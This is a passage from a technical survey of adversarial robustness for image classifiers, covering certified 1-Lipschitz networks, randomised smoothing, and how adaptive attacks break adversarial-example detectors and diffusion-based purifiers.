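Reznik and colleagues compared robust networks' choices with people's. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers put in different classes. The search for these pictures used only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients couldn't mislead it. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

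Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, which is about chance. The average across all four had to be about 50%, because every answer must agree with exactly one of the two classifiers a picture targets, so only the differences between classifiers are informative. None did clearly better than the others, although one that closely matched human judgement could have scored about 86%, since the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

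Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training moves a network's categories closer to human ones or further away. In an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, when a robust model and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

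These disagreements aren't failures of robustness in the usual sense. Adversarial training constrains a classifier only within a small distance of its training photographs, such as 4/255 per pixel value, and the generated pictures didn't have to stay that close to any photograph.

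## Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Robust accuracy measured with one attack can fall under a stronger one. One family of networks avoids this problem because their scores provably can't change faster than the input. For each image, the designer can calculate a distance within which no attack can succeed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on these networks. The best now certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, but only against changes much smaller than the usual ℓ∞ budget allows.

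### Lipschitz constants

Let F be the function that turns a picture into a list of class scores. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which every pair of inputs satisfies

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Distances are ℓ2 unless stated otherwise. If L is at most 1, the network is 1-Lipschitz, and its scores move no farther than its input does.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is W's largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. The constants of successive layers multiply. If one layer can at most double a difference and the next can at most triple it, the two together can enlarge it at most sixfold:

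L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K

Ten layers with a constant of 2 give a bound of 1,024, while ten 1-Lipschitz layers give a bound of 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant, but for an ordinary trained network it is usually too large to be useful. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the layers cancel out and the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, as Khan and colleagues note. Most designers instead make every layer 1-Lipschitz from the start.

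### From a score margin to a safe radius

Suppose the network gives the correct class a score that is M higher than that of its closest rival, and a perturbation δ changes the list of scores by d. The Lipschitz condition guarantees that ‖d‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The perturbation does most damage to the lead if it lowers the correct class's score and raises the rival's by the same amount, leaving the other scores alone. Each of the two scores then changes by ‖d‖/√2, so the lead shrinks by √2·‖d‖. The answer can't change as long as √2·L·‖δ‖ is less than M, which gives a certified radius of

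r = M / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the radius is about 0.71. This is five times the most common test radius in this research, 36/255 (about 0.14). A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of only 0.20 to certify that smaller radius. The calculation needs only the scores, so it takes a single run of the network. The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius, but the answer may still be wrong.

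A large margin is little evidence of robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

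### Building a 1-Lipschitz layer

The simplest method is to divide W by its largest singular value. This limits the layer's Lipschitz constant to 1, but it can leave the other singular values well below 1, so the layer shrinks most differences between inputs. Over many layers, the margins and the training gradients shrink too. *LipSSD* (2026), which describes a 1-Lipschitz object detector, therefore keeps all the singular values close to 1. A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects an input without changing the input's length.

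A penalty in the training loss can push W towards orthogonality, but it doesn't guarantee that W gets there. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build orthogonality into the formula for the weights:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

V is a trained matrix with fewer columns than rows, and W reverses the part of the input that lies along V's columns. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (a, b) into (−b, −a), so the input (3, 4) becomes (−4, −3) and its length is still 5.

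A convolutional layer of this kind works as follows:

1. Pad the feature maps and the trained filter V with zeros to the same size.
2. Take the Fourier transform of both. The convolution then becomes a separate matrix multiplication across the channels at each frequency.
3. At each frequency, compute W from V with the formula above (in its version for complex numbers) and multiply the channels by W.
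4. Transform the result back into feature maps and crop the padding.

For any V of full rank, none of these steps can enlarge the difference between two inputs, so ordinary gradient descent can train V without breaking the limit. Two earlier orthogonal layers, SOC and LOT, rely on approximations that Lai and colleagues warn can violate the limit in practice.

The Fourier transforms make such layers slow to train. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses no convolutions. It mixes channels with orthogonal matrices and moves information across the image by shifting some channels one pixel up, down, left or right. A shift only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector they form. During training, each update multiplies an orthogonal matrix by a small rotation instead of adding a correction to it. *LipNeXt* approximates the rotation to save time, and once per epoch it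 replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended a lot on how many channels were shifted. It was 62.2% with none shifted, 85.0% with a quarter and 79.0% with all. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel removes information about where a feature was in the image.

### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

A 1-Lipschitz network can have large margins only if its scores change almost as fast as the limit allows. ReLU makes this difficult because it sets negative values to zero, which removes any difference between two inputs in those values. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if a network has norm-limited weights and applies an ordinary increasing function such as ReLU to each value, it can have a slope of 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear. In the paper's experiments, ReLU networks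 under a tight limit kept most activations positive, which preserved the slope but made the networks nearly linear.

The absolute value function |x| illustrates this loss of slope. A norm-limited layer can turn x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). ReLU then sets the negative value to zero, and the next norm-limited layer can produce at most |x|/2 from the remaining value, which has half the slope of |x|.

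Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the values into groups and sorts each group. GroupSort with groups of two is called MaxMin. MaxMin turns the pair above into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the next layer can subtract the second value from the first and divide by √2 to get exactly |x|. Sorting only reorders the values, so the gradient keeps its full magnitude. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three-quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.5 points over MaxMin, so the choice among activations of this kind matters little.

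ReLU can still work in a layer with a skip connection, and several successful layers have this form. For example, the function x − 2·max(0, x) equals −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

### The best certified results

A 1-Lipschitz network may still have margins close to zero, so most training methods reward larger margins. One common method subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss, which keeps the loss high until the margin is large enough to certify a radius of ε. Lai and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every picture a large margin. Their loss function gives less weight to pictures that already have one, so training can concentrate on the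 others.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues measured or collected. LiResNet is a residual network from 2023 whose constant is not fixed at 1. Its training estimates each block's constant and penalises the product of these estimates. Lai and colleagues built BRONet from their reflection layers.

| CIFAR-10 | Weights, millions | Generated training images | Clean accuracy, % | Certified at 36/255, % | Certified at 108/255, % |
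|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| Reflection layers | 68 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

As with adversarial training, generated images helped, raising the certified accuracy of the 256-million-weight LipNeXt by 6.0 points at a radius of 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. Without them, making LipNeXt four times larger lowered its certified accuracy at the larger radius, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy.

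The type of layer matters much less. Lai and colleagues trained networks of 59 to 83 million weights on the generated images, using seven types of layer, and certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. One of these types, the Cayley layer, had reached 61.4% in a 2021 network, and it reached 77.7% with a newer design, more weights and generated images.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and a radius of 1.

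| ImageNet | Weights | Generated training images | Radius 36/255: clean, % | Radius 36/255: certified, % | Radius 1: clean, % | Radius 1: certified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
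| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads earlier work by 3 points at the smaller radius. The lead is that large over BRONet trained without generated images, but only 0.5 points over BRONet trained with them, even though LipNeXt has over 20 times as many weights. The gain at a radius of 1 is larger, but the only comparison there is with a network about a fortieth of LipNeXt's size.

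LipNeXt's more important advantage may be that it is practical to train at this size. On the same hardware, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the billion-weight LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 also kept rising with width, from 22.9% to 30.0% as a 32-layer network became four times as wide. Going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added less than a percentage point.

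### What the certificates cost and what they cover

Clean accuracy on ImageNet is still much lower than that of ordinary networks. LipNeXt, with two billion weights, reaches 57.0%, while a ResNet-50 with only about 26 million reaches 76.52% with ordinary training and 64.02% with standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt comes within about two points of an ordinary wide residual network, but its training included generated images.

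Almost all these certificates are also limited to the ℓ2 norm. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change all n input values by ε, which gives an ℓ2 distance of √n·ε. Converting an ℓ2 radius into a guaranteed ℓ∞ radius therefore requires dividing by √n, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for 224×224 ImageNet images.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
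| Largest ℓ2 radius in the tables above | 108/255 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ radius that it guarantees | 1.9/255 | 0.66/255 |
| Usual ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 radius needed to cover that budget | 1.74 | 6.1 |

Even the largest of these certificates covers less than a quarter of the usual ℓ∞ budget. A network may withstand larger ℓ∞ attacks than the conversion guarantees, but the certificate does not prove that it can.

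A designer can also limit sensitivity in the ℓ∞ norm directly. Anil and colleagues do this by keeping the sum of the absolute weights in each row of W at or below 1. The certified radius is then M/(2L), because a perturbation of size ε can lower the correct class's score by as much as Lε and raise another class's score by the same amount.

Requiring a built-in limit on sensitivity also rules out ordinary transformers. Attention multiplies parts of the input by weights that depend on the input, so there is no limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

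Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that computes the certificate can introduce errors. Some programs estimate the largest singular value with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that a formal analysis by Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code for one certified defence. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than that percentage allows. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its certificates need the same scrutiny.

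### Prototype classifiers with a sampled limit

Khan and colleagues apply the Lipschitz idea to prototype classifiers, which people can interpret more easily. A prototype classifier stores a typical example of each class and assigns a picture to the class of the nearest example. Distances computed from raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows, so a network φ first turns both the picture and the prototypes into short lists of features.

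Suppose an image's features are at distance 1 from the correct prototype and distance 3 from the nearest wrong one. Moving the features by e changes each distance by at most e, so the gap of 2 shrinks by at most 2e, and the classification can't change while e is less than 1. If the feature map φ has a Lipschitz constant of L, an input change of less than 1/L moves the features by less than 1. In general, a robust radius of ε in feature space guarantees a robust radius of ε/L in input space.

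This would be a certificate if L were known, but Khan and colleagues only encourage a small constant. During training, they add random noise to each picture x to get a neighbour y, and penalise the network when the features move too far:

penalty = max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²·‖x − y‖²)

They set L to 0.032. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs still violated the limit on MNIST, and 95% did on CIFAR-10. A much heavier penalty reduced the CIFAR-10 violation rate to 40% but cut clean accuracy from 75.5% to 67.0%. Even a violation rate of zero would not give a certificate, because random noise rarely points in the direction that stretches the features most, which is the direction an attacker looks for.

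The measured gains are mostly on MNIST. Under PGD at a budget of 0.20, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy, while all the models without it fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed the same average ℓ2 change (0.194) with and without the penalty. Khan and colleagues ran PGD from a single random start and did not use AutoAttack, so the accuracies may be too high.

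They also report a mistake in their early experiments, which used an attack designed to raise both the classification loss and the Lipschitz penalty. The two goals conflicted, which weakened the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was.

The theorem itself is sound, and an orthogonal network like those described above would supply the known constant it needs, but Khan and colleagues did not try using the theorem with such a network.

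### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces certificates without restricting the architecture. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier, whose answer is the class that f would choose most often if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ were added to the picture. The program estimates this answer and its radius as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh noise to each.
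2. Classify every copy with f and count the votes.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability of the winning class and an upper bound p_B on that of any other class, at a chosen level of confidence.
4. If p_A is greater than p_B, return the class with the radius

   r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

   Otherwise, decline to answer.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

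Brau and colleagues show that randomized smoothing provides a Lipschitz certificate in another form. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so it can change the vote only slightly. After conversion with Φ⁻¹, each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier f, so the method works for transformers as well as convolutional networks.

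Randomized smoothing has two main drawbacks. Its certificates are only probabilistic, though Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%. It also needs thousands to tens of thousands of classifier runs per picture, which has limited most tests to 1,000 pictures or fewer. More runs bring diminishing returns. If all 10,000 noisy copies of a picture get the same vote, the largest radius it can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 3.8σ. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a method intended to make certification fast enough for small computers such as the Raspberry Pi.

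Smoothing has the same difficulty with the ℓ∞ norm. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting the ℓ2 certificates from Gaussian smoothing gives state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results, but this conversion also divides the radius by the square root of the number of inputs. It isn't clear how the two approaches compare in accuracy. Hu and colleagues chose the radius of 1 because it is common in smoothing research, but they compare their results only with those of other Lipschitz networks.

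More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify. Denoised smoothing reduces this problem by cleaning each noisy copy before f classifies it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this with diffusion models, which work well without further training. The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as a single function and makes no assumptions about its gradients, so gradient masking can't invalidate the certificate.

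## Detectors and input purifiers as alternatives

Detectors, which flag suspicious images, and purifiers, which clean every image before classification, can be added to a trained classifier, whereas a redesigned or certified network has to be trained from scratch. Published robustness results for both detectors and purifiers have often been far too high, usually because the attack used in the evaluation did not properly account for the added component.

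### Ten detectors and their signals

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, mostly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detectors relied on four kinds of signal:

- Three used a neural network trained to recognise adversarial examples. One added an extra "adversarial" class to the classifier, one was a separate network that received the picture, and one read the classifier's middle layers.
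- Three used principal component analysis, which describes data as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much the data vary along each.
- Two used statistical comparisons. One tested whether a whole batch of pictures differed from ordinary ones, and the other measured how close a picture's features were to those of training pictures with the same label.
- Two altered the processing. One switched off random units and measured how much the answers varied from run to run, and the other blurred the picture slightly.

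Several detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. One that read the classifier's middle layers had caught 99% of the images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of unaltered images.

One signal used to detect adversarial examples was an artifact of the dataset. On MNIST, adversarial examples had unusually large values along the least important principal components. These components mostly describe border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in MNIST digits but slightly positive after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

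### Fooling the classifier and the detector at once

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The term ℓ falls as the attacker's target class overtakes the other classes, and c sets its weight relative to the size of the change. To attack a classifier and a detector together, Carlini and Wagner treated them as one network with an additional class, "adversarial", whose score is

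(D(x) + 1) · (the classifier's highest score)

Here D is the detector's output, which is positive when it rejects the picture. Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8. If D is 0.5, the additional class scores 12 and wins, so the system rejects the picture. If D is −0.5, the additional class scores only 4 and the picture passes. A perturbation that makes an ordinary wrong class win in the combined network therefore causes a misclassification and gets past the detector, and the attacker can search for it by following the gradient as usual.

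The detector has learned to recognise the perturbations that existing attacks produce, which are a tiny sample of those within the budget. There is usually another perturbation that changes the predicted class but lacks the property the detector recognises. The table shows how much larger the average perturbation had to be when the attack also targeted the detector.

| Detector | Dataset | Average ℓ2 change without detector | With detector |
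|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading the middle layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Closeness to training features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random units switched off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Random units switched off | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The detector that switched off random units was the hardest to break. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from the first attack, which used a combined score like the one above. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random choices of units and searched for one perturbation that gave the target class under all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time. They consider this detector the only one of the ten that they did not completely break, although the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked unchanged to people. The average ℓ2 change was 1.1,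 more than twice the usual budget of 0.5, so the detector might have kept some robustness in a standard test.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust at a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, although the classifier may be too slow to use. This result limits the advantage of detectors, which are attractive because detecting tampering seems easier than classifying a tampered image correctly.

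A system with a detector counts as robust on a picture x if it meets two conditions. It must accept the unaltered picture and classify it correctly, and it must either reject or correctly classify every altered version within ε. Given such a system, the new classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any picture within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of that picture.
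3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose the system is robust at 8/255 and an attacker has changed x by at most 4/255 to get x̂. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the original image x is within 4/255 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most 4/255 from x̂ and so at most 8/255 from x. The system classifies every accepted image in that range correctly, so the new classifier returns the right label.

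Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, which rejects any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2. This lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects unaltered images within ε/2 of a class boundary.

The proof doesn't show that robust detection is impossible, or that it is as hard as classification at the same budget. It also doesn't provide a practical classifier, because step 2 requires searching thousands of dimensions for an accepted picture, which is generally intractable for a neural network. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier did. Tramèr thinks this unlikely because nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time at classification to gain robustness, and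 the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of training data. This judgement is based on current methods rather than the proof. The proof also requires a distance metric between pictures, so it doesn't cover attacks that paste a visible patch onto an image.

### Using the proof as a check

The result is most useful for judging whether a detector claim is plausible. Tramèr compared the claims for 14 published detectors with the best known robust classifiers at half the budget. For 12 of the detectors, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The examples below are the CIFAR-10 claims of Miller and colleagues (2019), Ma and Liu (2019), Roth and colleagues (2019), and Raghuram and colleagues (2021).

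| Detector | Norm and budget | Claimed accuracy with detection, % | Best classifier at half the budget, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75 | 30 |
| Raghuram and colleagues | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56 | 10 |
| Ma and Liu | ℓ∞, 4/255 | at least 96 | 85 |
| Roth and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66 | 79 |

The figure for Raghuram and colleagues comes from subtracting three error rates from 100%. The classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images, and the detector rejected 20% of clean images and missed 19% of attacks, which leaves at least 56%. On MNIST, the same detector missed at most 5% of attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one with the other, and the attack used in the evaluation must have been too weak.

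A claim that passes the check is plausible but can still be wrong. The detector by Roth and colleagues passed, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it in 2020.

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks, and their results closely match the proof. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. At least with these methods, a detector therefore seems to achieve similar certified accuracy at about twice the budget.

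### Compression, cropping and random resizing

The simplest purifiers are ordinary image-processing operations. JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels discard some of the fine detail that perturbations use. Cropping and resizing move the picture, so a perturbation no longer lines up with the filters it was designed to exploit. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed a set of such transformations, and Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed random rescaling. Athalye and colleagues broke both defences by averaging gradients over random draws.

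Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that the averaging was mostly unnecessary. They repeated published attacks on five randomised defences, including these two, with only one random draw per step, and the attacks still succeeded 96.1 to 100% of the time. For random rescaling, 200 gradient computations per picture worked as well as the original 30,000. An attack that takes many small steps gets a new random draw at each step, so the effects of individual draws largely cancel out over the run.

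Stronger random transformations reduce a classifier's accuracy, so the designer trains it on transformed images until its predictions barely change. But if the predictions are the same with and without the transformation, the transformation can't be protecting the classifier.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a single input value x. One class is centred at +1 and the other at −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier picks the class from the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. The table shows the results of their formulas for an attack of up to 0.5 and a random number with a standard deviation of 1.

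| | Clean accuracy, % | Still correct under attack, % of those correct before | Still correct under attack, % of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random number added | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Classifier retrained for it | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

The defence first adds robustness and then loses it as the classifier adapts, by the measure Gao and colleagues use (middle column). It never improves robust accuracy as usually defined (last column). The results differ because the defence makes the classifier wrong more often without an attack, and the middle column excludes images that are already misclassified.

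Experiments with real networks gave similar results. Gao and colleagues tested a ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes, using up to six of the 25 kinds of transformation in the BaRT defence. Fine-tuning on transformed images brought clean accuracy back above 90%, and attacks then succeeded almost every time. Random transformations can still hinder an attacker who knows little about them and can send only a few queries. The results also don't affect randomised smoothing as a certification method.

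### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models made purification much more ambitious. Instead of blurring or compressing the picture, they replace part of its detail with new detail typical of real photographs. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It works as follows:

1. Mix the input picture x with Gaussian noise z:

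   x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

A diffusion-based purifier first adds random noise to the input picture. A parameter α controls the amount: a value close to 1 adds little noise, and a value close to 0 leaves almost nothing but noise. A diffusion model, which has learned to estimate the noise in a picture, then removes this noise in many small steps. Each step also adds a little fresh noise, so two runs on the same input give slightly different results. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned picture.

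The noise should mask the perturbation but leave the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues prove that the statistical difference between clean and adversarial images shrinks as the noise increases. This supports the idea, but it doesn't guarantee that the difference is small enough at the noise level the defence uses.

They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound explains why too much noise is harmful, but it never falls below the size of the perturbation, so it doesn't prove that purification removes anything.

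Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack up to 5.44 percentage points higher than that of the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. To test against adaptive white-box attacks, they had to compute the gradient through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results takes memory in proportion to the number of steps, so they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and needs only a fixed amount of memory. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

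### Attacks through the whole process

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a better way to compute the attack gradient. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker can backpropagate directly through this shortened process. The resulting gradient is only approximate for the full defence, but PGD using it reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% using adjoint gradients.

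They also attacked other purifiers, most of which had been evaluated using BPDA. ADP and GDMP use methods similar to DiffPure's, while DISCO reconstructs images without a diffusion model.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Accuracy under BPDA, % | Accuracy under attacks through the purifier, % |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO | 47.18 | 0.00 |

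The BPDA attack had defeated the denoising front end of Boytsov and colleagues, which barely changed the input image. The attack was weak against diffusion-based purification, probably because a diffusion model redraws much of the image's fine detail.

AutoAttack also overstated DiffPure's robustness. With the same kind of gradient, it left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with averaging over 20 random draws. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaging, and direct backpropagation through the whole defence wherever memory allows. Direct backpropagation left SODEF, a test-time defence without a diffusion model, with 49.28% accuracy, lower than the 53.69% of the same classifier without the defence.

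DiffPure seems to add robustness, because the WRN-28-10 classifier behind it was trained in the ordinary way and has none of its own at this perturbation budget. But DiffPure's robust accuracy is at most 46.84%, about the same as the 48.45% that the same architecture reaches with standard adversarial training. This eliminates its reported lead over the best adversarially trained networks.

*DiffAttack* (2023) likewise reports successful attacks on diffusion purifiers. It explains that general-purpose attack frameworks had failed on them because of vanishing or exploding gradients, memory requirements and the purifiers' randomness.

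The amount of noise remains hard to choose. Lee and Kim found that clean accuracy fell steadily as they added more. According to *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), adversarial inputs can also disturb the denoising. One remedy is to start from pure noise and use the input only to guide the generation, which removes the need to choose a noise level. But the input must still influence the result enough to preserve the object, and an attacker can try to exploit that influence.

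### A test-time defence for vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP are expensive to retrain, so defences that work only at test time are especially appealing for them. One of the most striking recent claims comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*. Their Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD) combines a detector with a correction:

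1. Make 31 altered copies of the picture by random cropping, JPEG compression, coarser brightness levels, noise and blurring.
2. Compute CLIP's features for each copy, and keep the 16 copies with the most confident predictions.
3. Measure how the features of each copy differ from those of the input picture. If most of them have moved in the same direction, the picture is probably adversarial, because the alterations have partly undone the attack.
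4. If the agreement between these directions exceeds 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, move the input's features 2.5 times the average shift in that direction. Otherwise, use the average features of the copies.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a CLIP model with DBD averaged 93.8% accuracy on attacked images from ten datasets, but only 67.8% on the unaltered images. Accuracy that rises under attack is a warning sign. Here the attacker knew the correct labels but ignored the defence, and pushed each image directly away from its correct class. Reversing the push reveals that class, even for images that CLIP normally misclassifies. When Liu and colleagues let the attack use CLIP's own predictions instead of the true labels, accuracy on six of the datasets fell to 66.8%, close to the clean accuracy.

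The adaptive attacks on DBD covered only Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. They followed approximate gradients through DBD and averaged them over its random alterations. With 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 1.29%. The other adaptive test, on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, used a budget of only 1/255 and ten steps, and left accuracy at 50.79%. A longer attack would probably lower that further.

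Liu and colleagues report that about 81% of the adaptive examples at 4/255 still exceeded the detection threshold, and conclude that such attacks remain detectable. This is weak evidence because they report no attack that tried to lower the score. A high score can also help the attacker. Once the attack controls the direction in which DBD moves the features, crossing the threshold makes DBD move them two and a half times as far the wrong way. A fair test would add the score to the attacker's loss, as Carlini and Wagner did with the detectors of 2017.

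### Compared with changing the architecture

**Clean accuracy.** Purifiers and detectors can start from the most accurate ordinary classifier, whereas adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points on average. Part of this advantage disappears in use. A detector that wrongly rejects 20% of clean images reduces clean accuracy more than adversarial training does, unless a person can review the rejected images. DBD barely changed CLIP's clean accuracy on average, but lowered it from 55.7% to 44.9% on satellite images.

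**Computation at test time.** A redesigned residual network classifies an image in a single pass. A small detector network adds little computation, but the detector that randomly switches off units needed 30 passes in Carlini and Wagner's tests. DBD processes 32 versions of each image and takes 0.025 seconds per image, compared with 0.181 seconds for R-TPT, a rival test-time defence. A diffusion purifier's computation grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) describes this as a critical bottleneck for practical use.

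A new architecture usually needs adversarial training from scratch. A purifier requires no change to the classifier, and one diffusion model can serve many classifiers that handle similar images. The diffusion model still needs training, though, and defences that use strong random transformations usually require fine-tuning the classifier as well.

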